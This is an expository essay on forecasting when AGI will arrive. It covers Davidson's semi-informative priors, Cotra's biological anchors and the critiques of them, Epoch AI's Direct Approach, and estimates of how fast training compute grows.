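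Davidson tried to guard against this by including classes that could support high values as well as low ones. He says he chose these four because he could derive meaningful constraints from them, not because they were the most relevant. That makes it less likely that he picked them for the values they gave, but it favours classes that are easy to quantify.

Hindsight can also bias the first-trial probability. It is supposed to be what someone could reasonably have believed in 1956, but forecasters choose it today, knowing that decades of research have not produced AGI. If that knowledge leads them to choose a lower value, they count the failures twice, once in the first-trial probability and once in the update.

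The choice of class also affects how many virtual successes to use, a point Davidson credits to a joint review of his report by the philosopher Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Many would be justified if AGI belonged to a single class of about equally difficult cases, but it is loosely linked to several different classes, so few should be used. For example, if AGI were just another mathematical conjecture with a known 1/170 chance of success each year, 64 years of failure would not lower that chance, and the probability of success by 2036 would be 9.0%. With one virtual success, the probability is 6.4%.

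### Making do with few cases

Davidson deals with weak evidence mainly by combining many arguments, each from a different class. He hopes that together they will narrow the range of reasonable values, even if none deserves much trust alone. This works best when the arguments err in different ways. His classes rely on different facts, but the same person interpreted all of them, so a general tendency to be too hopeful or too sceptical about technology would affect every figure.

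Another remedy is to correct for remembering only successes, since a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the fields that tried for a century and got nowhere. Davidson says he tries to do this in his conservative figure of 1/300. With N = 76, which matches the median of his 11 successes, a field would have a 57% chance of success within 100 years, and he reduces this to 25%. Forgotten failures could account for the whole reduction if, alongside the 11 successes, another 14 comparable efforts had not succeeded within a century. He doesn't have such a count, and he also chose a low figure because he thinks AGI requires an unusual number of separate achievements.

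He suggests two ways to get better data. One is to list goals that were as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, and see how often the fields achieved them. The other is to collect predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed ambitious or crazy at the time, and see what share came true. Both would reduce the bias, as long as whoever draws up the list doesn't choose entries by how they turned out.

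A forecaster can also check that the same prior doesn't predict too many breakthroughs in other technologies, such as Davidson's class of technologies under way in 2020. Suppose ten fields each start with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and no past failures. The prior then predicts 1.7 breakthroughs in the first decade, far above Davidson's limit of 0.5. At 1/100 it still predicts 0.9, and this falls to 0.5 only if researchers have already been trying for about 90 years on average across the fields. His limit of 1/100 for the first-trial probability is therefore generous if many of the fields are young. At 1/300, even ten new fields would produce only 0.3 breakthroughs. Davidson puts very little trust in these numbers, partly because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list of ten.

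A related objection is that the method would give a sizeable chance to almost anything, such as discovering the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people have been failing to find it for much longer, and there is more reason to think it impossible. This is a fair answer, and it shows how much of AGI's first-trial probability depends on a serious field trying to build it.

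### A field with enough cases

Forecasters of company sales have far more data, so they can test their reference classes. Theising used about 300,000 yearly observations of 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019 to forecast sales growth over one, three, five and ten years. For each firm, an algorithm finds similar past firms, matched for example on recent growth and profit margins, whose later sales were already known at the time of the forecast. The distribution of those firms' later growth rates is the forecast. Theising requires at least 20 firms in a class, more than Davidson has in his class of STEM successes.

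Theising tests each way of choosing classes by checking where firms' actual growth falls in their forecast distributions. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes land in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Theising compares classes based on industry codes, on the size of a firm's sales, and on similarity across several measures at once. Past profit margins and past sales growth were particularly useful measures. Condensing a larger set of measures into a few combined ones before looking for similar firms improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

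Even this much data doesn't identify a single correct class. A class of all firms can also do well on the test if the economy stays stable, although it gives a growing start-up and a declining manufacturer the same forecast, because the test measures calibration and doesn't reward narrower distributions. Selection bias also remains, since the ten-year growth rates come only from the roughly 48% of firms in the data that survive that long. The method also assumes that the relationship between a firm's features and its later growth stays similar over time, which is a much safer assumption for sales than for technologies invented a century apart.

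AGI forecasters have no comparable test. Davidson would like to apply his method to a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, and see whether the probabilities it produces would have been about right. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing historians of technology, among others, into AGI forecasting, and these historians would be well placed to compile such a list.

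### When did the attempts begin?

After choosing a first-trial probability, the forecaster has to decide when to start counting failures. Failures before the start date should be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. A later option is 2000, around when a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain first cost as little as $1 billion. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since society began.

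The table gives his chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date, again as seen from the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The choice among modern start dates matters much only when the first-trial probability is high, since failures barely change a low probability. Starting in 5000 BC seems to make AGI very unlikely whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson considers that result misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to a year in the 20th century, although technology advanced much more slowly in the Bronze Age.

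He corrects for this by weighting each year, so that the years from 1956 to 2020 count as one trial each on average and earlier years count for less. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then contains 168 trials if the weights follow world population, 220 if they follow world economic growth, and 139 if they follow the growth of French income per person, his stand-in for technological progress. With the French income weights and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.1%, not far below the 4.2% for a 1956 start.

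An early start date has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success, starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 and then observing 139 failures gives the same forecast as starting in 1956 at 1/239. Someone who thinks the ancient failures matter can therefore keep the 1956 start and choose a larger N.

The late start date matters less as time passes. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who uses 1/100 and starts in 2000 counts 26 failures and gives AGI a 7.4% chance within ten years. With a 1956 start, the chance is 5.6%.

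### Counting research instead of years

Calendar years don't reflect how much the field has grown. Davidson cites one count of 22,400 AI researchers who published in 2019. He therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the cumulative researcher-years put into AI.

Davidson uses percentage increases in research because of how he thinks research works. In a common economic model, the level of technology A rises at a rate of δ × L × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. As long as φ is below 1, which the historical evidence supports, adding up progress over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R², so every 1% increase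 in R raises A by 2.01%. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which means that the chance is also constant for each 1% increase in R.

He rejects the simpler option of treating every researcher-year as one trial. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, that would concentrate most of the probability of AGI in a period of about 20 years, which is far more precise than he thinks anyone can be. Forecasters would also still assign the same chance to AGI arriving in the next year after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure.

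To get a first-trial probability for the new unit, he asks how fast a typical research field grows. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field that grew at that rate should get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster. Davidson's preferred figure is about 11% a year, from the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers. At that rate, the total of researcher-years rises about 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so each calendar year counts as 2.5 typical years. The 64 years up to 2020 become about 160 trials and the 16 years up to 2036 become 40. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

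40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

This 8% is about twice the 4% from calendar years, even though the forecaster now counts many more failures. Growth estimates for AI research range from 3% to 21% a year, which would give probabilities from 3.2% to 11%. The 8% would also fall to 5.1% if typical fields grow at 8.6% a year, the top of the range for individual fields in Davidson's source. If the historical successes behind the 1/300 starting probability came from fields that grew as fast as AI, that probability already reflects fast growth and needs no adjustment.

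### Counting compute

Davidson's other unit is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. This assumes that progress toward AGI comes from larger training runs. To convert between research and compute, he uses a rough estimate based on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of image recognition 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed therefore halved about 5.5 times while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

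At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute counts as about 11 typical calendar years. Davidson's count starts with the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Over that period, compute became 10¹¹ times cheaper and spending rose from $1 to about $4.6 million, so training compute grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if compute grows slowly after GPT-3 and 13% if it grows quickly.

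The exchange rate is a weak point because it comes from one study of one task. Those chances would be 13% and 22% if one doubling of research were worth only one doubling of compute, and 4.4% and 8.1% if it were worth ten.

Davidson also makes three estimates from the amount of computation in human learning and in evolution. Averaged over slow and fast growth, these give 12%, 18% and 22%. The two highest include few failures because they start only at about 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 already used some 300 times that. His central figure for compute, the average of all four approaches, is 15%, compared with 4% for calendar years and 8% for researcher-years. The increase from 8% to 15% comes partly from the later start dates rather than from the unit itself.

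### Did compute grow as Davidson assumed?

The compute version needs a forecast of its own, the size of the largest training run in 2036. Davidson assumed that compute would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, which is two orders of magnitude. In his conservative case, the most expensive run by 2036 costs $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3. That adds 1.3 orders of magnitude, for a total of 3.3. In his aggressive case, the run costs $100 billion and the total is 6.3. (The caption of one of his tables gives $100 million for the aggressive case too, which is a misprint.)

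The conservative case was outdated after about five years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. Such a run would have cost $100 million or less only if the price of compute had fallen 77-fold in five years, whereas Davidson expected a 100-fold fall over sixteen years.

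Growth was also faster than the average pace in Davidson's aggressive case, at 0.64 orders of magnitude a year compared with 0.39. This would be true even if Epoch AI's estimate were three times too high. Davidson said there was reason to suspect that the conservative case was too low, because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He still gave the two cases equal weight in his central estimate.

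Faster growth raises the forecast by bringing more trials each year, but lowers it because more trials have already failed. With N = 300 and five doublings of compute to one of research, the next tenfold increase after GPT-3 had a 2.2% chance of producing AGI. After Grok 4, the chance for the next one is 2.0%, so the failures have barely lowered it. But tenfold increases came much faster than in the conservative case, taking about a year and a half between GPT-3 and Grok 4 instead of almost five years. If that pace continued, the chance of AGI per year would be about 1.3%, roughly three times what the conservative case implied in 2020.

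If it doesn't continue, the forecast falls. Someone who still expected the largest run of 2036 to match Davidson's aggressive case would now put the chance of AGI by then at about 6%, down from the original 13%, because half of the growth has already happened without producing AGI.

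## How much computing power might AGI need?

A requirement-and-growth model requires an estimate of how much compute AGI needs, while Davidson's method of counting orders of magnitude as trials does not. Since no training run has produced AGI, forecasters have mostly based this estimate on the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence.

### Early forecasts from the brain

In 1988, Moravec estimated the computing needed to reproduce the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion operations per second. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and forecast that a supercomputer would match that by 2010. Supercomputers did so in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them do what a brain does.

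The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and expected human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power, and by 2011 he had centred his forecast on 2028.

Kurzweil and Legg now have a reputation for foresight, although neither of their predicted dates has arrived. Their forecasts look good because they agree with many current ones, which is also why people still cite them. Suppose ten people had each used a brain comparison to forecast AGI, with their dates spaced five years apart from 2005 to 2050. Whenever AGI arrived in that period, someone would have been right to within three years. A fair test of the method would therefore need every brain-based forecast from the time, including Moravec's.

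### What it takes to run a brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the most detailed attempt to estimate compute requirements from biology. She began with the compute needed to run a brain, then estimated how much it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

Scott Alexander's explainer, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the rough calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra relied on a longer investigation by Carlsmith (2020), also for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the number in several ways. One method adds up what neurons and synapses do. Another starts from a part of the brain whose function computers can already reproduce and scales up to the whole brain.

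Carlsmith's limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP's worth of processing erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as plausible.

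Cotra expected artificial networks to be less efficient than brains. She centred her estimate of the compute needed to run a transformative model on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a wide spread on either side.

### From running to training

Training a network takes far more compute than running it briefly, and biology has no single counterpart to training. Cotra therefore used several anchors, each based on a different guess about what training resembles.

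The lifetime anchor compares training an AI to a human growing up. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra adjusted this figure upward because machines learn less efficiently than children.

Three neural-network anchors assume that a brain-sized network learns the way that networks did in 2020. Their formula is

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per sample × number of samples

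The observed trend that larger networks need more data gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ samples for a network of this size. Cotra called the seconds per sample the horizon, meaning the amount of experience the network needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback on predicting the next word comes within about a second, while feedback on managing a project might take months. At a horizon of one second, training takes 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP, and this figure grows in proportion to the horizon. Cotra could not know which horizon AGI requires, so she split the possibilities into short, medium and long.

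The genome anchor treats the human genome, about 750 million bytes, as the parameters that evolution trained. This parameter count is far smaller than that of a brain-sized network, but each training sample covers a long stretch of an animal's life.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Tiny worms called nematodes make up most of it. About 10²¹ creatures at 10⁴ FLOP per second each, over 10¹⁶ seconds, come to 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Alexander's later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10⁴⁵.)

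| Anchor | Approximate requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴, plus an allowance for slower learning | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³⁰ to 10³⁴ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 10³³ to 10³⁷ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁰ | 15% |
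| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

These ranges hold the running cost at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Cotra's own distributions are wider because she let that vary too.

She combined the anchors into a mixture, which averages their probabilities and not their FLOP figures. If Fᵢ(C) is the chance that C FLOP would be enough when anchor i is right, and wᵢ is the anchor's weight, then

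chance that C FLOP is enough = w₁F₁(C) + w₂F₂(C) + …

Evolution affects only a tenth of the probability in the mixture, whereas its 10⁴¹ FLOP would dominate an average of the FLOP figures. Cotra chose the weights by judgment. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor happen to total 35%, and so do the anchors that require more, together with the possibility that none is enough. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon range, at around 10³⁵ FLOP.

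### From FLOP to dates

To get a date, Cotra projected the largest training run anyone would pay for in each year. She assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper, that better algorithms would gradually reduce the amount required, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the economy. The probability of AGI by a given year is the share of the mixture that the year's largest run would cover. This gave a probability of about 46% by 2050 and a median of 2052. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median.

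Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than the median requirement. Closing that gap in 32 years requires effective compute to grow by an average factor of 2.4 a year.

### Do the anchors contain information about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that biological anchors don't show how much computing power AGI would need. In his view, a brain and a trained network use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses doesn't help estimate the other unless someone also knows how the two designs are related, which nobody does. He considered evolution an even worse guide, since it worked through random mutation while engineers use methods that calculate which changes to a network will help. On this view, averaging several anchors doesn't help because none of them is relevant.

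Yudkowsky also expected that if 2020 methods were going to take until 2050, researchers would find a different way of building AI long before then. In that case, even a correct estimate of what 2020 methods required would have given too late a date.

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-leading Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors work better as bounds than for pinpointing a date. They describe ways to build transformative AI with enough compute, and researchers may find ways that need less. The forecast then becomes roughly the date by which transformative AI should be feasible even if no one has a better idea. Cotra's report did state its assumption that training would take less compute than evolution did.

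This answers the charge that Cotra mistook evolution for a blueprint, but only if rerunning evolution on a computer would work. In the prize-winning critique *Biological anchors external review*, Lin doubts that it would. It requires a set of possible network designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set. Without one, 10⁴¹ FLOP might produce nothing of interest.

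A simulated evolution also needs a world for its creatures to live in. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post about this requirement, suggests ignoring the worms and giving each human-sized creature one graphics card, about 10 billion in all. At 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the cards would use about half as much compute as Cotra's estimate allows for nervous systems, so simulating the world wouldn't change the estimate's order of magnitude. But the cost of simulating the world might fall more slowly than the cost of training networks, which could make the evolutionary bound harder to reach relative to the other anchors.

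A bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. The evolution anchor is about 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, a gap that would take 47 years to close at 2.4-fold growth a year.

### How the growth inputs fared

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided an early comparison for Cotra's growth inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Rose Hadshar and the institute then ran Cotra's model with the tournament's forecasts of hardware prices, spending on the largest training run and gains in the efficiency of image-recognition training, keeping her compute requirement unchanged.

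With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. In the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave only a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% a year by 2100, which is one sign of transformative AI. Slower growth in compute explains only part of their scepticism. Most of it must come from doubts about the compute requirement, or about whether meeting it would transform the economy. The same pattern appeared in the institute's exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

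By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of hardware prices and training costs had already shown that some of the tournament's forecasts were inaccurate. Hadshar finds this striking because the participants made their forecasts two years after Cotra did, and for a nearer date.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Alexander's retrospective asks why her original date now looks too late, and finds the main cause in her growth inputs. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Davidson's later model of AI takeoff with Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices. On algorithms, they expected a gain of about 30% a year and Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a factor of 3. (The retrospective also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for growth in raw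 compute, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built yet. That assumption made the error worse, but most of the error was already in the 16-month figure, which is only a 1.7-fold gain per year. Alexander attributes this larger part to the choice of task, since later research found much faster progress on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like the image test.

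The table separates the two kinds of error. It shows when effective compute would reach three possible requirements, assuming it was twelve orders of magnitude below 10³⁵ in 2020 and grows at a constant rate.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | 2.4-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 2044 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10³⁵ | 2052 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³⁸ | 2059 | 2047 | 2035 |

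The 3.6-fold column gives earlier dates than Cotra's because she expected growth to slow after the mid-2020s. If the requirement is 10³⁵, raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by ten years. Correcting only the algorithmic gain, from 1.3 to 3, brings it forward by nearly nine years. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast became 2030.

Alexander concludes that one bad parameter spoiled an otherwise good model, and that the choice among horizons mattered little compared with the growth rate. The second conclusion holds only if growth is fast. A thousandfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by about three years at 10.7-fold annual growth, but by about eight years at the rate Cotra's median implies.

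Several critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model rested on a few rough guesses, and briefly mentioned the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for core inputs such as the halving time of compute prices. The model put less than 10% probability on dates as early as Alexander's estimate of today's median. If it had used a distribution for the algorithmic gain that included a factor of 3, it would have given those early dates more weight, even with the same central estimate.

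### What remains untested in the requirement

The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but none of them has been confirmed. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If AGI took until 2045 despite fast growth in compute, the corrected model would be badly wrong, probably because it underestimated how much compute AGI requires.

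Training runs have already exceeded some of the lower estimates of the compute AGI needs, without producing AGI. If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, Grok 4's 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 100,000 times the computation in a human lifetime. The lifetime anchor is therefore tenable only with a very large allowance for AI learning less efficiently than humans. The short-horizon range starts about one order of magnitude above that 2020 equivalent, so training runs will soon test it too. These comparisons depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With Cotra's 1.3-fold annual gain, the same run would be equivalent to only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

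Alexander also uses measurements of AI systems' time horizons to judge the anchors. Leading systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he rules out the anchor based on a horizon of seconds. He thinks a horizon of years is unnecessary too, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks. But METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's measures how much experience a network needs per training sample. A system trained mostly to predict the next word, with feedback at every word, can complete a task that takes a person hours, so its success doesn't refute the short-horizon anchor and could even support it.

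He points out that dropping the extreme anchors barely changes the result, because the high and low ones cancel. They cancel because of the weights Cotra gave them. If Cotra had moved the long horizon's 15% to the short horizon, half of the probability would have been on anchors that need less compute than the medium horizon, and the median would have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, to the bottom of the medium range.

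David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422*, found a different problem with Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. By his account, she put the gap at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, partly by comparing human inventions with natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

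That can't be right if algorithms improve. At Cotra's own rate of 1.3-fold a year, twenty years of progress would shrink the gap by a factor of 190, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is almost the whole allowance. At 3-fold a year, it would shrink by more than nine orders of magnitude. The comparisons may be evidence of how well engineers usually do against evolution, but even with a corrected growth rate they can't establish which year's algorithms the compute requirement assumes. The rest of the model depends on that year because it starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020.

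Other readers rejected the idea that the model had a single flaw. Some argued that letting models compute for longer before answering, which sped up progress from 2024, was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted and the anchors had omitted. Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Others suspect that if a higher algorithmic gain had produced a date that seemed absurd in 2020, Cotra would have adjusted other inputs. Nobody can test this, but the model had enough adjustable inputs to make it possible. Her 2022 update reached 2040 through several changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

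### A requirement from text instead of brains

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu introduced in 2023, estimates the same quantity without drawing on biology. It does so by estimating the compute needed to train a model whose scientific writing an expert judge could not easily tell from a human's. The reasoning is that a model that can produce work of that standard can do the science.

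It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the performance of many language models. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next one:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Epoch AI uses central values of 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

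The excess loss, L − E, also determines how easy the model is to detect. Each token of the model's text gives an ideal judge, on average, L − E units of evidence that a machine wrote it, measured as a natural logarithm of the odds. Reaching odds of 9 to 1 takes ln 9, or 2.2 units. Human judges are slower than ideal ones by some factor s, so

tokens a judge needs = s × 2.2 ÷ (L − E)

A model that can fool a judge for twice as many tokens must have half the excess loss. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the compute required is proportional to the number of tokens for which the model can fool the judge, raised to the power 1/α + 1/β, which is 6.5. Fooling the judge for twice as many tokens therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

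Nobody has measured how many tokens a transformative model should be able to produce undetected. Epoch AI polled its own staff and got an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The slowdown factor s also comes from a poll, with a median of 53, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. In the table, s is fixed at 53, the scaling law is set to its central values, and the judge must reach odds of 9 to 1.

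| Tokens the judge needs | Requirement before adjustment (FLOP) | After Epoch AI's adjustment (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (low end of the poll) | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5,600 (a typical scientific paper) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 21,000 (middle of the poll) | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 222,000 (high end of the poll) | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The polled range alone spans 13 orders of magnitude before the adjustment and more than nine after it. At 10-fold growth a year, nine orders of magnitude take nine years to cover. The staff started from the length of a scientific paper, but the middle of their range is almost four times that length, which raises the unadjusted requirement by a factor of several thousand.

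Epoch AI makes another judgment in adjusting the result, which it regards as a soft upper bound because someone may find a way to automate reasoning with less compute than imitating human text requires. It therefore multiplies the result's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. It also lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, since that run had not produced transformative AI.

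The scaling law is fitted to data, but it too becomes less reliable when extrapolated this far. Lowering β by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.23, raises the unadjusted middle estimate by four orders of magnitude. The formula also describes models trained on internet text, while the forecast concerns scientific work.

Combined with projected growth in investment and progress in hardware and algorithms, the Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029, and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of a simple extrapolation, not as its overall view.

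### What an analogue can supply

The brain analogy gives an estimate of the computing power needed to run a brain, to within about two orders of magnitude either way, because researchers can count the brain's parts and physics sets an upper limit. But the estimate is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, as Moravec's forecast shows. Machines reached the speed he thought necessary years before 2010, without producing AGI.

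Training compute, by contrast, depends on the learning method, and brains and networks learn differently. The evolution anchor could serve as an upper bound, but only if rerunning evolution would work and simulating its environment would take a feasible amount of compute. The lifetime anchor is not a lower bound in principle, because a machine might learn more efficiently than a child. The absence of AGI despite increasingly large models is better evidence against low compute requirements than anything in biology.

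The forecast date comes from the middle of the distribution. Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP is close to the Direct Approach's unadjusted 10³⁴, but this is weak evidence for either figure. Cotra's median depends on weights that she chose, and the Direct Approach could have given anything from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ with a different answer from its staff poll. Both are convenient starting points for a prior, but a forecaster who uses either should spread the probability over at least ten orders of magnitude and remove the low values as training runs pass them without producing AGI.

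## How fast will training compute grow?

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster must also assume how fast training compute will grow. Cotra's forecast looks late more because its growth inputs were too low than because of its compute requirement. Growth in raw training compute, which excludes gains from better algorithms, is the easiest part to measure, yet estimates published since 2018 range from 2.3-fold to more than 11-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from researchers' choices about which models to count and where to start the trend.

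### From training runs to a growth rate

Companies rarely publish how much compute a training run used, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, used two methods. One counts the operations needed to process a training example and learn from it, then multiplies by the number of examples. The other multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the fraction of that speed reached in practice, which OpenAI usually assumed was a third. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, and both methods put its training compute at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3.

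Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the next step is to fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The usual fit picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year and doubles every 3.6 ÷ b months. Fivefold annual growth, for example, means a slope of 0.70 and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

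To estimate how much chance affects the slope, researchers draw a new sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, and refit the line, usually hundreds of times. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 each time, to allow for errors in the estimates. The resulting interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which models belong on the list, and changing the selection rule can move the slope outside it.

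### From one steep line to three eras

In 2018, OpenAI fitted a trend to 15 systems and estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. The trend no longer held by 2020, when the most compute-intensive model, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

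Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems and divided their history into three eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. It then began to double every 5.7 months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, using two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest, and compute within this group doubled every 9.9 months.

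Sevilla and colleagues also refitted OpenAI's period with 31 models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had described those years fairly well. Extending the window to early 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. Either a single trend had slowed down, or a few rich companies had jumped to a higher trend line around 2016, which made overall growth look faster than it was. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because funding rose sharply when the large models appeared. Forecasts that treat a one-time jump as continuing growth will be too high.

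But they picked the large models by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced that choice. A looser cut-off lengthened the group's doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The bigger problem is that the main fit included fewer than 20 large models, and the 95% interval for their doubling time ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months.

### Frontier rules, windows and outliers

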